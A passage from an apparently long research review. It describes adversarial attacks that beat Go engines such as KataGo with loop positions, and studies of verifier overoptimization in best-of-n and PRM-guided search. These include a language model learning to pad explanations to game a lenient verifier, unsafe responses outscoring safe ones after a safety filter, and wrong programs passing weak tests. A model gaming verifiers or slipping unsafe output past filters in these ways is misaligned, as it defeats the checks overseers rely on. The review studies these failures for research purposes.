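| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger loop | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine-round engine | Ninth adversary | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Nine-round engine | Bamboo-joint adversary | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |

These shares greatly understate the attacks' compute relative to the repairs alone, because most of each engine's training took place before its repair began. The nine-round repair used about 6,600 GPU-days, including the compute for all the adversaries that the engine trained against. The bamboo-joint adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, equal to about a fifth of the repair's compute but only 5% of the compute for the engine's whole training.

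Almost all of the compute for the repair went into finding attacks. Over the nine rounds, training the engine took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the first round, the engine's results at 300 visits had levelled off by 14 GPU-days. An adversary that has settled on one plan produces similar positions from game to game, so the engine only has to correct its value estimates for those. The adversary has to find a mistake and then learn to set it up against an engine that searches, and that search adds compute to every training game.

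The defender therefore has less work to do in each round, but the attacker needs only one kind of loop that the engine still misjudges. In an interview that Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu explained why there are so many kinds. The outcome of a fight between groups depends on how many liberties each has, which liberties they share, the size of any enclosed spaces and sometimes the interaction of three or four groups. These factors combine in an enormous number of ways. Self-play covers the ordinary combinations fairly well but rarely produces the ones with loops. The network doesn't apply enough of what it learns from the ordinary combinations to those with loops, whereas a person can often grasp the idea from a few examples.

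Neither repair trained the engine on loops that were both numerous and varied. KataGo's added positions were varied but came up in less than 1% of games. The nine-round engine played adversaries in 18% of its games, but it faced only nine, and each mostly repeated one plan. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work, if someone can find attacks more efficiently. Their results show that training on a few variants doesn't teach the network to handle loops in general, but leave open whether training on thousands would.

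### Replacing the convolutional network

For the third repair, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go engine built on a vision transformer. This network divides the board into squares of two points by two, and each layer can combine information from any of them without passing it from neighbor to neighbor, as a convolutional network does. The engine learned only from games against itself, so it could not have copied the flaw from games played by convolutional engines.

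The transformer engine was weaker than KataGo and needed a lot of search to play well. The team estimated that it came close to the best human rating in history at 32,768 visits and passed it at 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals. A fine-tuned adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing loops of stones. Pelrine also beat it by hand at that setting and found this the easiest of the cyclic attacks to carry out.

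Fine-tuning the attacker took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the 563 used to train the engine. The attacker's entire training history used 467% as much compute as the engine's training. The transformer had received very little training by KataGo's standards, so the result is evidence about what causes the blind spot but doesn't show how much compute an attack on a fully trained engine would take.

Several details make it unlikely that the transformer was failing for an unrelated reason. The original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits despite being a very weak player. The fine-tuned adversary also beat a small convolutional engine that the team had trained the same way for comparison, so its attack did not depend on the transformer's design. When the researchers built a position with a loop on an 11×11 board, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of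 winning at 512 visits, although Black was winning. Moving one stone to break the loop lowered the estimate to 1.7%, which was correct. With 2,048 visits, the estimate for the original position fell to 6.5%, which was also roughly right.

The adversary still won often on 13×13 boards, which suggests that depth is not the transformer's main limitation. If 16 layers were too few to follow a loop around a full-size board, the problem should fade on smaller boards. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem. They also changed only the main body of the network, keeping KataGo's input features and output layers.

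### Weighing the explanations

The transformer result shows that convolution isn't necessary for the blind spot. Wu's account of how KataGo miscounts liberties could still be right for KataGo, since a transformer might learn a different shortcut that fails on the same positions. Convolution may also make the problem worse. Both of the team's engines became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger during training, but the convolutional one became vulnerable at a lower level of play.

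Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play leaves gaps in what an engine learns. An engine that plays only copies of itself may have no reason to explore unusual positions, and it can settle on a way of judging groups that works in all the games it sees. One of the transformer's games against professionals slightly supports this. The transformer lost after misplaying a notoriously difficult opening sequence, which early versions of KataGo also misplayed until their training included positions from it. Two different kinds of network had therefore developed the same gap after learning from self-play.

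Self-play doesn't seem to be necessary for the weakness either. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, one purely convolutional and the other with some transformer layers. They then had each network play the original cyclic adversary from 24 positions in which a loop had already formed. The convolutional network lost 70% of the games and the mixed one 24%. Some of the losses may reflect general weakness, because neither network was as strong as a full KataGo. Still, the convolutional network's predictions of who would end up owning the stones in the loops were mostly wrong and confident. Loops are rare in human games too, so the more likely cause is their rarity in the training data, whether or not the data come from self-play.

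Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, so its 24% may not hold up against one. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also did well against the original adversary until they fine-tuned one to beat it. The mixed network still judged loops poorly. The true answer is always −1 or +1, and its mean squared error was 1.07, slightly worse than the 1 that a network would score by always answering 0.

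The rarity of loops can't fully explain the failures, because the engines kept failing on new loops after training on many others. In the interview, Wu blamed a combination of rare data and rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups. One such rule is to judge whether an enclosed point is a secure liberty by counting how many of the four diagonal points around it the opponent controls. The rule usually works but fails for some loops, and human beginners make the same mistake until someone explains it.

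Training on a few kinds of counterexample corrected the engines' shortcuts only for similar cases. It is not yet clear whether this reflects a general limit of deep learning or a lack of variety in training, because every engine tested used deep learning and was trained with too little variety. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a population of different opponents, or using the approach that worked in the board game Stratego, but they did not test either on Go.

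A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described two possibilities. KataGo might almost have the right concept, with one or two bugs that more training could fix, or it might have so many errors that a new attacker could always find another. The repairs so far suggest that the second possibility is true of how KataGo handles loops.

### Where Go engines stand now

Retraining has made KataGo much better at judging loops. Wu said in the March 2026 interview that it now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But he called the underlying problem unsolved, since nobody knows how to make a network reliable on every such position. He expects that some large loops with the right combination of features will still defeat it.

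KataGo has also changed considerably since the last published attack. According to its update log, it gained a larger type of network in May 2024 and a stronger network from an outside contributor in March 2026. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger type because that would have required extra engineering work. In mid-2026 KataGo adopted transformers. The analysis service AI Sensei reports in *Transformers are here* that the new networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. These may include some fights with loops, but better play against ordinary opponents has been a poor predictor of robustness throughout these experiments.

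No published study appears to have trained a new adversary against any of these later networks, so the most recent measurement of KataGo's robustness is still the attack on the May 2024 network. That attack won 56% of games when the network used 65,536 visits, about a thousand times as many as it needs to play at a superhuman level.

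## Controlled experiments: choosing the best of many finished answers

Researchers can always compare a Go engine's estimate with the true result, because the rules determine who won, but they can seldom check written answers so directly. To find out whether more sampling improves the selected answer or only its score, they need a second measure of quality that isn't used in the selection. Researchers have used answer keys, a larger reward model, stricter program tests, a safety classifier and, in one case, an exact calculation. Most of these measures have errors of their own, which limits what a rise or fall in measured quality can prove.

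### Where the curve turns

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) gave an early report of best-of-n going wrong. They built GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and fine-tuned a language model to write solutions. For each training problem they sampled 100 solutions, labeled each by whether its final answer was right, and trained a verifier to predict the label. When the verifier selected among 100 samples per problem, a model with 6 billion parameters and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a model about 30 times larger that answered without a verifier.

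The 6-billion-parameter system kept improving up to 400 samples per problem and then got worse. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that beyond this point the risk of finding a wrong solution that the verifier overrates outweighs the benefit of further search. Consistent with this explanation, they also found that a small verifier worked well with a large generator, which they take as a sign that verifiers may rely on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

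They also chose the final answer by a vote among the highest-scoring solutions. This worked best with the top three to five of 100 samples, and with about the top 30 of 3,200. A single overrated solution can't win such a vote unless other high-scoring solutions share its answer.

The answer key is a good but imperfect measure of whether a solution is correct. A solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and about 1.7% of the problems seem to be ambiguous or broken. But the verifier learned to predict agreement with an answer key, and the test measured success the same way, so a mismatch between the two goals can't explain the decline. Broken problems are also an unlikely cause, because they limit accuracy at every sample size.

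Gao and colleagues studied the shape of the curve more closely. Their "gold" reward model, the large one that supplied the true scores, had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies trained on its preferences had between 3 million and 3 billion. The task was to respond to a broad range of written instructions. For best-of-n, the true score of the selected response followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}}$$

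R is the average true score of the selected response, on a scale where an unselected response averages zero and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold scores. The expression under the square root is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected responses has moved from the model's ordinary output. For best-of-n, this divergence depends only on n. The logarithm is the natural logarithm. α is the initial gain in R per unit of d, and β determines how quickly that gain shrinks as d grows. Both depend on the reward model and must be fitted to data. The true score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β.

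At n = 1,000, for example, the divergence is 6.908 − 0.999 = 5.909, so d is 2.43. With the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score is 2.43 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.43), or about 0.95. The same coefficients give:

| Responses sampled (n) | d | True score of selected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

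The decline is slow because d grows with the square root of log n. In this example, selection would not lose all its benefit until n reached about 24 million. The decline was much faster in the opening section's worked example because the verifier gave one type of wrong answer a higher score than any right answer could get.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula to fit their data rather than deriving it from a theory. They settled on its form using experiments with up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with 60,000, where it still predicted the true score well. None of the simple formulas they tried fitted the proxy score, which kept rising.

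Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the true score peaked later. In the example, halving β moves the peak from 147 samples to about 24 million. More training data also raised the true score and reduced overoptimization, although the coefficients changed less regularly than they did with model size. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Quadrupling the data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times gave no improvement. There was weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to selection, whether they reached that error through size or data.

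The size of the model writing the responses mattered less. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with better responses and gained less from selection, but the true scores of both models peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and true scores was nearly the same.

Within this experiment, the gold model's scores are the truth by definition, so any response that it wrongly favors counts as a good one. This makes the results harder to apply to human judgement. The proxies learned from the gold model's preferences, and selection can exploit any errors they share with it without a decline showing in the results. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people want, and that correlations between reward models might make it unrepresentative. The measured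 decline is real, but quality as people would judge it could start to fall earlier.

### A process reward model that kept improving

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem and saw no overall decline in accuracy when a process reward model (PRM) chose the answer. They used MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems than GSM8K, and a generator fine-tuned from GPT-4. Human annotators labeled about 800,000 steps as correct, incorrect or neutral. The researchers trained the PRM to predict these labels and scored each solution by multiplying its step scores, which estimates the probability that every step is correct.

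At n = 1,860, the solution that the PRM scored highest was correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The PRM's lead over majority voting and over an outcome reward model widened as n grew. In one example that Lightman and colleagues picked out, the generator solved a trigonometry problem only 0.1% of the time. At that rate, about two of the 1,860 solutions would be correct, and the PRM ranked a correct one first.

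The outcome reward model did worse with the same solutions. On the easiest fifth of the problems, its accuracy fell slightly as n increased, while the PRM's held steady. Easy problems are a good place to look for this effect because the first few samples nearly always include a correct solution, so further sampling adds little except more chances to pick a wrong solution that the model overrates. On hard problems, the benefit of finding a correct solution could hide the same harm.

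The choice of solutions to label probably contributed to the PRM's robustness, along with the step labels themselves. During most of the data collection, Lightman and colleagues sent annotators the wrong solutions that the current PRM scored highest, and they retrained it over ten rounds. This corrected errors that best-of-n would otherwise find. They trained the outcome model on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, without targeting its errors in this way.

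Two smaller experiments separate the effect of the labels from that of the choice of training data, using the large PRM in place of human annotators. When reward models were trained on the same solutions with different labels, the one given step labels was clearly the best at choosing among 500 solutions. Labeling high-scoring wrong solutions instead of random ones made step labels about 2.6 times as efficient. Repeatedly retraining the model that selected solutions for labeling was unstable and brought no further gain.

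This approach is somewhat like retraining Go engines on positions from their attackers, but the opponent is much easier to defend against. The generator was fixed, so after each round of corrections it drew solutions from the same distribution instead of searching for a new weakness in the PRM.

The final answer was again the proxy for a solution's correctness. This should, if anything, have favored the outcome model, which was trained on that criterion, unlike the PRM. The test counts a solution with the right answer and a bad step as correct, but the PRM should give it a low score. The grading therefore probably doesn't explain the PRM's advantage. The advantage also held on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, where choosing among 100 solutions gave 72.9% accuracy with the PRM and 63.8% with the outcome model.

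This result is consistent with the best-of-n law. If a scorer's β is small, the answers it chooses can keep improving well past 1,860 samples before they start to get worse, and the PRM still gave high scores to some wrong solutions. The result does show that a few hundred samples are not always enough to make a learned verifier do harm.

### Program tests that accept wrong answers

Verifiers that aren't learned can also have exploitable errors. Programmers often check code by running it on a few inputs, and a wrong program can pass. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured what happens when a language model keeps writing programs until one passes, using two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the tests supplied with each task as the verifier, then checked whether the accepted program was correct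 using the much larger test sets in the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

These tests accept or reject a program but do not rank the ones that pass, so accuracy cannot exceed the share of passing programs that are correct. Suppose 10% of a model's programs for some task are correct and another 5% are wrong but pass. If the model retries until a program passes, it will end up with a correct one two times in three, however many attempts it makes.

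The ceiling was lower for weaker models, because more of their passing programs were wrong. Several of them could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, and such tasks were common. Fewer than 90% of passing programs were right on 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and on 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks.

The results so far level off but do not decline. A decline appears when Stroebl and colleagues penalize wrong programs, reasoning that a hidden bug can be worse than no program at all. A right program scores 1, a wrong one scores −C, and finding nothing scores 0. If a share p of the passing programs are right, accepting one scores p − C(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above C/(1 + C). With C = 4, more than 80% of passing programs must be right for an attempt to be worthwhile.

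Sampling a few programs is still worthwhile for most models, but sampling many is not. The first attempts solve the easy tasks, where passing programs are mostly right. Later attempts go to the hard tasks, where a larger share of passing programs are wrong. At C = 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even if computation was free. At higher values of C, the best limit was sometimes zero. Wrong programs increased steeply for some models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, and much more gradually for the Code Llama family. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference.

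The decline therefore depends on the assumed penalty for a wrong program and on continuing to try tasks after several failed attempts. Extra attempts here do not replace a correct program with a wrong one, although they can when a learned verifier ranks the candidates. A user who stopped after a few failures would avoid most of the loss.

The extended tests had faults too. The maintainers of MBPP+ had already removed 21 broken tasks. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 28 more because every program that passed the ordinary tests, from any model, failed the extended ones. The main cause was a bug in how the extended tests compared large numbers. They dropped another 29 because some programs passed the extended tests but failed the ordinary ones, and reported that this second exclusion made little difference. Any bugs that the extended tests still miss would lower the true ceilings further.

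*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports an apparently opposite pattern, with wrong outputs from stronger generators passing a fixed check more often. The two findings can both be true if one concerns the share of wrong programs that pass and the other concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose every correct program passes. A weak model is wrong 60% of the time, and 10% of its wrong programs pass. A strong model is wrong 10% of the time, and 30% of its wrong programs pass. The strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, yet only 3% of its accepted programs are wrong, compared with 13% of the weak model's. A better generator can therefore make a verifier look worse while making the whole system more reliable. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also finds that adding more language-model judges can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted if the judges share blind spots.

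### A safety filter followed by a reward model

Many systems use one learned score to filter out unsafe responses and another, from a reward model, to pick the best of the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies how errors in the two scores combine. The filter lets through a few unsafe responses, and the reward model may then rank one of them above all the safe ones.

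The first experiment uses an artificial case where the truth is known exactly. 39% of responses are safe and accepted, 1% are unsafe but accepted, and the filter correctly rejects the remaining 60%. The safe responses have a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2. The learned reward is the true reward plus random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe responses and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

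The filter accepts 39 safe responses for every unsafe one. Above a learned reward of 1.6, however, unsafe responses outnumber safe ones by about 65 to one, because a safe response would need an error of four standard deviations to score that high. Small samples seldom contain a score above 1.6. As the number of samples grew from one to 8,192, the share of selected responses that were unsafe rose from 2.3% to 99.96%, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among the accepted responses kept the unsafe share near its starting level, so ranking by learned reward caused the increase.

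Real reward models gave mixed results. Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful responses and sampled 256 responses to each from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, filtered the responses, and a reward model ranked those that remained. With the Beaver reward model, the unsafe share of selected responses rose from 9.1% at n = 1 to 13.4% at n = 256. With Skywork, it fell to 6.8%.

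The responses, the filter and the safety labels were identical in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the ranking. At n = 256, about 1.6% of selections with either reward model were unsafe because the filter had accepted no safe response. In another 11.7% of selections with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork, an unsafe response outscored an available safe one. Extra sampling can therefore make the same filter errors more or less harmful, depending on how the reward model scores the responses that the filter accepts.

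The weakest part of this test is its measure of safety, a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark. Wachi and colleagues say they do not regard it as ground truth. If it wrongly flags some kinds of harmless response and Beaver scores them highly, part of the increase would come from the classifier's errors. A second learned judge, which penalized both unsafe and unhelpful responses, also gave lower scores with Beaver as n grew. This makes the result more credible, but both measures come from learned models. The artificial case does not have this problem, although the researchers chose its noise to produce the effect.

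### Measuring a verifier's errors in advance

These results differ so much between verifiers that it would be useful to predict the harm from a verifier before using it. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a setting with an exact true score. They trained a language model against imperfect verifiers and did not search at inference, so their results bear on best-of-n only indirectly.

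The task was to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role, and there are only 124,416 possible requests. A program can therefore check them all and list every minimal set of features that determines a decision. An explanation scores well if the features it cites belong to such sets (precision) and if it covers at least one set fully (recall). It loses points for being too long or for stating the wrong decision.

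Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven degraded verifiers and measured each one's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations of different true quality, with ties counting as half. Next they trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps, using the exact score only to monitor the results. The model's true score was 0.731 before this training. The final column gives the result of each run at the settings shown.

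| Verifier | Its defect | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score (control) | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | Ignores the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores unnecessary features | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Ignores precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Noisy, 15% | Misreads citations at random | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse | Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
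| Outdated | Lacks one of the rules | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Reads citations imperfectly | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The judge's selection error comes from a separate check on the training tasks. The range for the outdated verifier covers the removal of two different rules.

The sufficiency verifier produced the clearest overoptimization. It rewards an explanation whose cited features are enough to determine the decision, and citing extra features never lowers the score. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. In the first run, the verifier's average score on held-out tasks ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The recall-only verifier, which also doesn't penalize padding, ended at 0.974 with a true score of 0.692.

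The outcome-only verifier soon gave every explanation full marks, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps. Random noise mostly wasted effort, and the noisy verifiers ended up underrating the model. The coarse and outdated verifiers did little harm because they usually ranked explanations in the right order, even when their scores were wrong.

Selection error explains much of this pattern, but the direction of a verifier's errors also matters. Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if it overrates explanations on average and pessimistic if it underrates them. In their main experiments, the loss of true quality was roughly proportional to selection error times the share of training steps with any signal. For optimistic verifiers, the loss per unit of this product was 2.3 times as large. They argue that this is because an optimistic verifier can reward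 a bad habit the model can learn, while a pessimistic one mostly fails to reward good work.

When the researchers repeated the experiments with other software, hardware and models, the direction of the effect replicated more reliably than its size. Training against the sufficiency verifier reduced true quality in all ten repeat runs, by more than two standard errors in seven. The losses were between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and the researchers could not find out why the losses had shrunk. Optimistic verifiers again did more harm per unit, but the estimate of the ratio was imprecise.

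Selection error alone would be a poor predictor of how well best-of-n performs with many samples. In the opening section's worked example, the verifier that misordered only 2% of right–wrong pairs failed at large n, while the one that misordered 20% did not.

The true score in this study still has limits. The program computes the decisive features without error, but a second program has to identify which features an explanation cites, and the researchers checked its output with a language model rather than with people. They also chose how the score combines precision and recall. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real access policies, the model that padded its explanations got the highest combined score, 0.779, although its precision was among the lowest. The differences were within the margin of error, but they show how a score that reveals padding on one set of tasks can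 miss it on another.

A verifier's measured quality can also change while the verifier stays the same. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) considers answers that must meet two requirements, one of which has its own verifier. On GSM8K, an answer had to be correct and in a specified format. A common audit of the format verifier measures how often it scores an answer that meets both requirements above one that does not, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

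Further training raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 42% to 98%, and the audit result dropped from 0.92 to 0.51. Yet the format verifier still detected badly formatted answers 99.5% of the time. Nearly all the remaining failures were well formatted but wrong, and a format verifier cannot distinguish those from successes. Even a perfect format verifier would get 1 − q/2 on this audit, where q is the share of failures that are correctly formatted. As q rose from 0.16 to 0.96, its result would fall from 0.92 to 0.52.

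Best-of-16 selection also got worse. After the training, the 16 samples included a successful answer for 93% of problems, up from 87%, but the selected answer was successful for only 67%, down from 73%. Picking a well-formatted answer at random would give roughly 72% before the training and 66% after it, so the selector seems to have relied mostly on format, which stopped helping once nearly every answer was well formatted. A verifier that works well with one generator may therefore add almost nothing with a better one. This is not overoptimization, because accuracy fell without any increase in the number of samples.

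Retraining a verifier in response to a misleading audit can damage it. In experiments on electrocardiogram data, Cieślak and Łubiński retrained a verifier after its audit result fell, using fresh outputs labeled by overall success. The verifier became worse at detecting violations of its own requirement, and more violations got through when it was used to select answers. Correct labels alone would not solve this, because a well-trained generator produces too few violations to learn from. Keeping examples of violations in the retraining data prevented the damage. For the audit, Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each verifier on failures of the requirement it is meant to check. Arunkumar and colleagues' fixed test explanations have a similar advantage, because the mix of failures does not change as the generator improves.

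## Benchmark studies: step-by-step search guided by process reward models

Beam search and tree search use the verifier at every step, not only on finished answers. They can abandon a solution as soon as it goes wrong and use the remaining compute on others. But the verifier can make a mistake at many points, and everything the model writes later depends on the steps already chosen.

### Why an error costs more in the middle of a solution

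Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model gets each step right 80% of the time, and it never repairs a wrong step. A single attempt succeeds about 11% of the time, and four independent attempts include a correct one 37% of the time. Now suppose the model writes four versions of each step, and a perfect verifier picks a correct one whenever there is one. This generates as much text as four full attempts but succeeds 98% of the time.

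Most of that gain disappears if the verifier picks a wrong step in one round out of ten, because the search then gets through all ten rounds only 35% of the time. The same error rate lowers the success rate of best-of-4 much less, from 37% to 33%, because the verifier chooses only once.

In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) prove a version of this compounding. A wrongly pruned branch can't be recovered, and a branch that the process reward model (PRM) overrates can dominate the search. In a beam search that keeps four of 16 candidates, one overrated start gets four of the next 16 continuations. The PRM may well overrate those too, since they contain the same flaw. If they fill all four places in the next round, every final solution will share that flawed start. In best-of-16, the same flawed start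 would affect only one solution in 16, although that solution could still be selected.

The success of step-by-step search should therefore depend on how accurate the step scores are. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) reports that tree search can need fewer samples than best-of-n when the signal at each step is informative. A survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), reports that search is more efficient when guided by a perfect verifier than by a learned PRM. The benchmark studies test whether real PRMs are accurate enough to guide search well.

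### When larger budgets stopped helping beam search

In 2024, Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-n on 500 MATH questions, using Google's PaLM 2 model and budgets of up to 256 solutions. They used the same rule to choose each method's final answer, then measured the accuracy of those answers.

Snell and colleagues first trained a PRM on the human step labels published by Lightman and colleagues, but even best-of-n could easily exploit it. They suspect this happened because the labels were for solutions by a GPT-4 model, which differed too much from PaLM 2's. With Lightman and colleagues' PRM, the selected solutions had kept improving as the number of samples grew to 1,860, so robustness may depend on training the PRM on solutions from the same model whose solutions it will score. Snell and colleagues then trained a new PRM on continuations sampled from PaLM 2.

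Beam search was clearly better than best-of-n at small budgets. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often fell behind. The results also depended on difficulty. Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five difficulty levels of about 100 each, based on how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as its budget rose from four to 256, while best-of-n did not. On the third and fourth levels, beam search consistently did better. Neither method made much progress on the hardest questions.

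Their explanation is that the PRM already judges most solutions to easy questions correctly, so further selection mainly amplifies the irrelevant features it rewards. On harder questions, the model seldom finds a right answer unaided, and the benefit of the PRM's guidance outweighs the harm from its errors. The decline on easy questions is good evidence of overoptimization because it comes from comparing larger and smaller versions of the same beam search. However, the size of the decline is uncertain because there are only about 100 questions per difficulty level.

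Some of the solutions that beam search favored ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. In one example, the model converts between invented units and correctly arrives at 40, with a score of 0.92. It then repeatedly adds lines such as "And we're done!", most of which score about 0.9. The PRM estimates the chance of ending with the right answer, and an empty remark doesn't change that chance, so padding keeps the score high without risking a mistake. The answers in this example and a second padded one are still right, so padding may not be what lowered accuracy. The very short solutions are a more likely cause, because they skip reasoning that the problem may need.

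Lookahead search, which generates a few more steps before scoring each candidate, generally did worst for a given amount of computation. Snell and colleagues take this as another sign of exploitation, since lookahead optimizes the PRM's score hardest. This is weak evidence, because looking three steps ahead quadruples the computation per candidate. The search could therefore consider only a quarter as many candidates, which might explain the result without any exploitation.

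Choosing the method and its settings by problem difficulty worked better than using either method on every problem. In some cases it nearly matched best-of-n while using a quarter of the budget, such as 16 solutions instead of 64. When the difficulty estimates came from the PRM, the benefit shrank at large budgets.

### Guided search against repeated sampling

Yu and colleagues found a similar crossover with two other models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. On GSM8K, PRM-guided search trailed by about five points with 32 solutions, the smallest gap they reported for a whole benchmark.

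Yu and colleagues tested two verifiers. The process reward model (PRM) learned from a public set of step labels. The outcome value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, learned only from whether finished solutions were right. The beam search kept b partial solutions and generated eight continuations of each, and the researchers compared its b finished solutions with b independent ones. The search therefore generated roughly eight times as many steps for the same number of finished solutions, so a lack of computation can't explain the cases where it did worse.

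The table shows how many percentage points search was ahead of repeated sampling in coverage with DeepSeekMath.

| MATH problems | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +8.5 | −11.6 | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 2 | +18.9 | −24.4 | +23.0 | −6.0 |
| Level 3 | +12.1 | −42.5 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 4 | +13.5 | −43.8 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
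| Level 5 | +2.5 | −37.8 | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 4, left out of training | +8.1 | −46.1 | +14.1 | −25.8 |
| Level 5, left out of training | +5.0 | −39.1 | +1.2 | −32.8 |

Yu and colleagues report an overall gap on MATH, with 32 solutions, of nearly 30 points for the PRM and about 20 for the value model. Their figures by difficulty level imply a somewhat larger gap for the PRM with DeepSeekMath. The gap grew with problem difficulty, steadily for the value model and up to level 4 for the PRM. Leaving a difficulty level out of training widened the gap by another 6.5 to 8.9 points for the value model, but by only one or two for the PRM.

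To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues examined runs in which the value model chose eight of 64 candidates at each step. They had the generator complete each partial solution several times (four on GSM8K, 16 on MATH) and counted it as workable if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failures, the candidates at some step included workable partial solutions, but the value model chose none of them. In the rest, the generator produced no workable candidate at some step. A better verifier might not have prevented every failure in the larger group, because a partial solution counted as workable even if only one of 16 completions succeeded. Yu and colleagues did not repeat this analysis for the PRM.

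As on GSM8K, the fact that search does worse than repeated sampling is not enough to show overoptimization. Coverage rewards diversity, which puts search at a disadvantage. Thirty-two solutions from a beam search may share their first few steps, and if those steps are wrong, all 32 fail.

One of Yu and colleagues' remedies shows how strong this effect is. They chose candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked. Because the value model's scores are probability estimates between 0 and 1, they would have had almost no influence on the choice at the highest randomness setting. Yet this nearly random selection kept at least one workable partial solution more often than taking the top eight, by 6 points on MATH and 11 on the levels left out of training. The top eight probably resembled one another and shared the same mistakes. Random selection would be a poor way to choose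 a single answer, but it spreads the risk. Losing diversity does real harm when an exact checker can pick out the correct solution, as in formal theorem proving, because coverage is then the right measure, as Yu and colleagues note.

Another of their experiments comes closer to showing overoptimization. They held the number of finished solutions at eight and increased the number of candidates per step, giving the verifier more to choose from. Coverage did not improve, and in some cases it fell. The experiment compares larger and smaller versions of the same search, as a test for overoptimization should, but the finished solutions may have become more alike rather than worse.

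### Twenty-three problem sets, one answer each

The choice of measure matters less in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025), because every method had to return a single answer. The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen team and the PRM of the same size that the team released with it. The table gives average accuracy over 23 problem sets and the amount of text each method generated, relative to best-of-8.

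| Method | Accuracy | Text generated |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, scored by the last step | 72.7% | 1 |
| Beam search, keeping four | 71.9% | 2.6 |
| Greedy search, six candidates per step | 71.6% | 0.7 |
| Majority vote among eight | 71.4% | 1 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 2.3 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 10.9 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 8.0 |
| At least one of eight correct | 79.8% | 1 |

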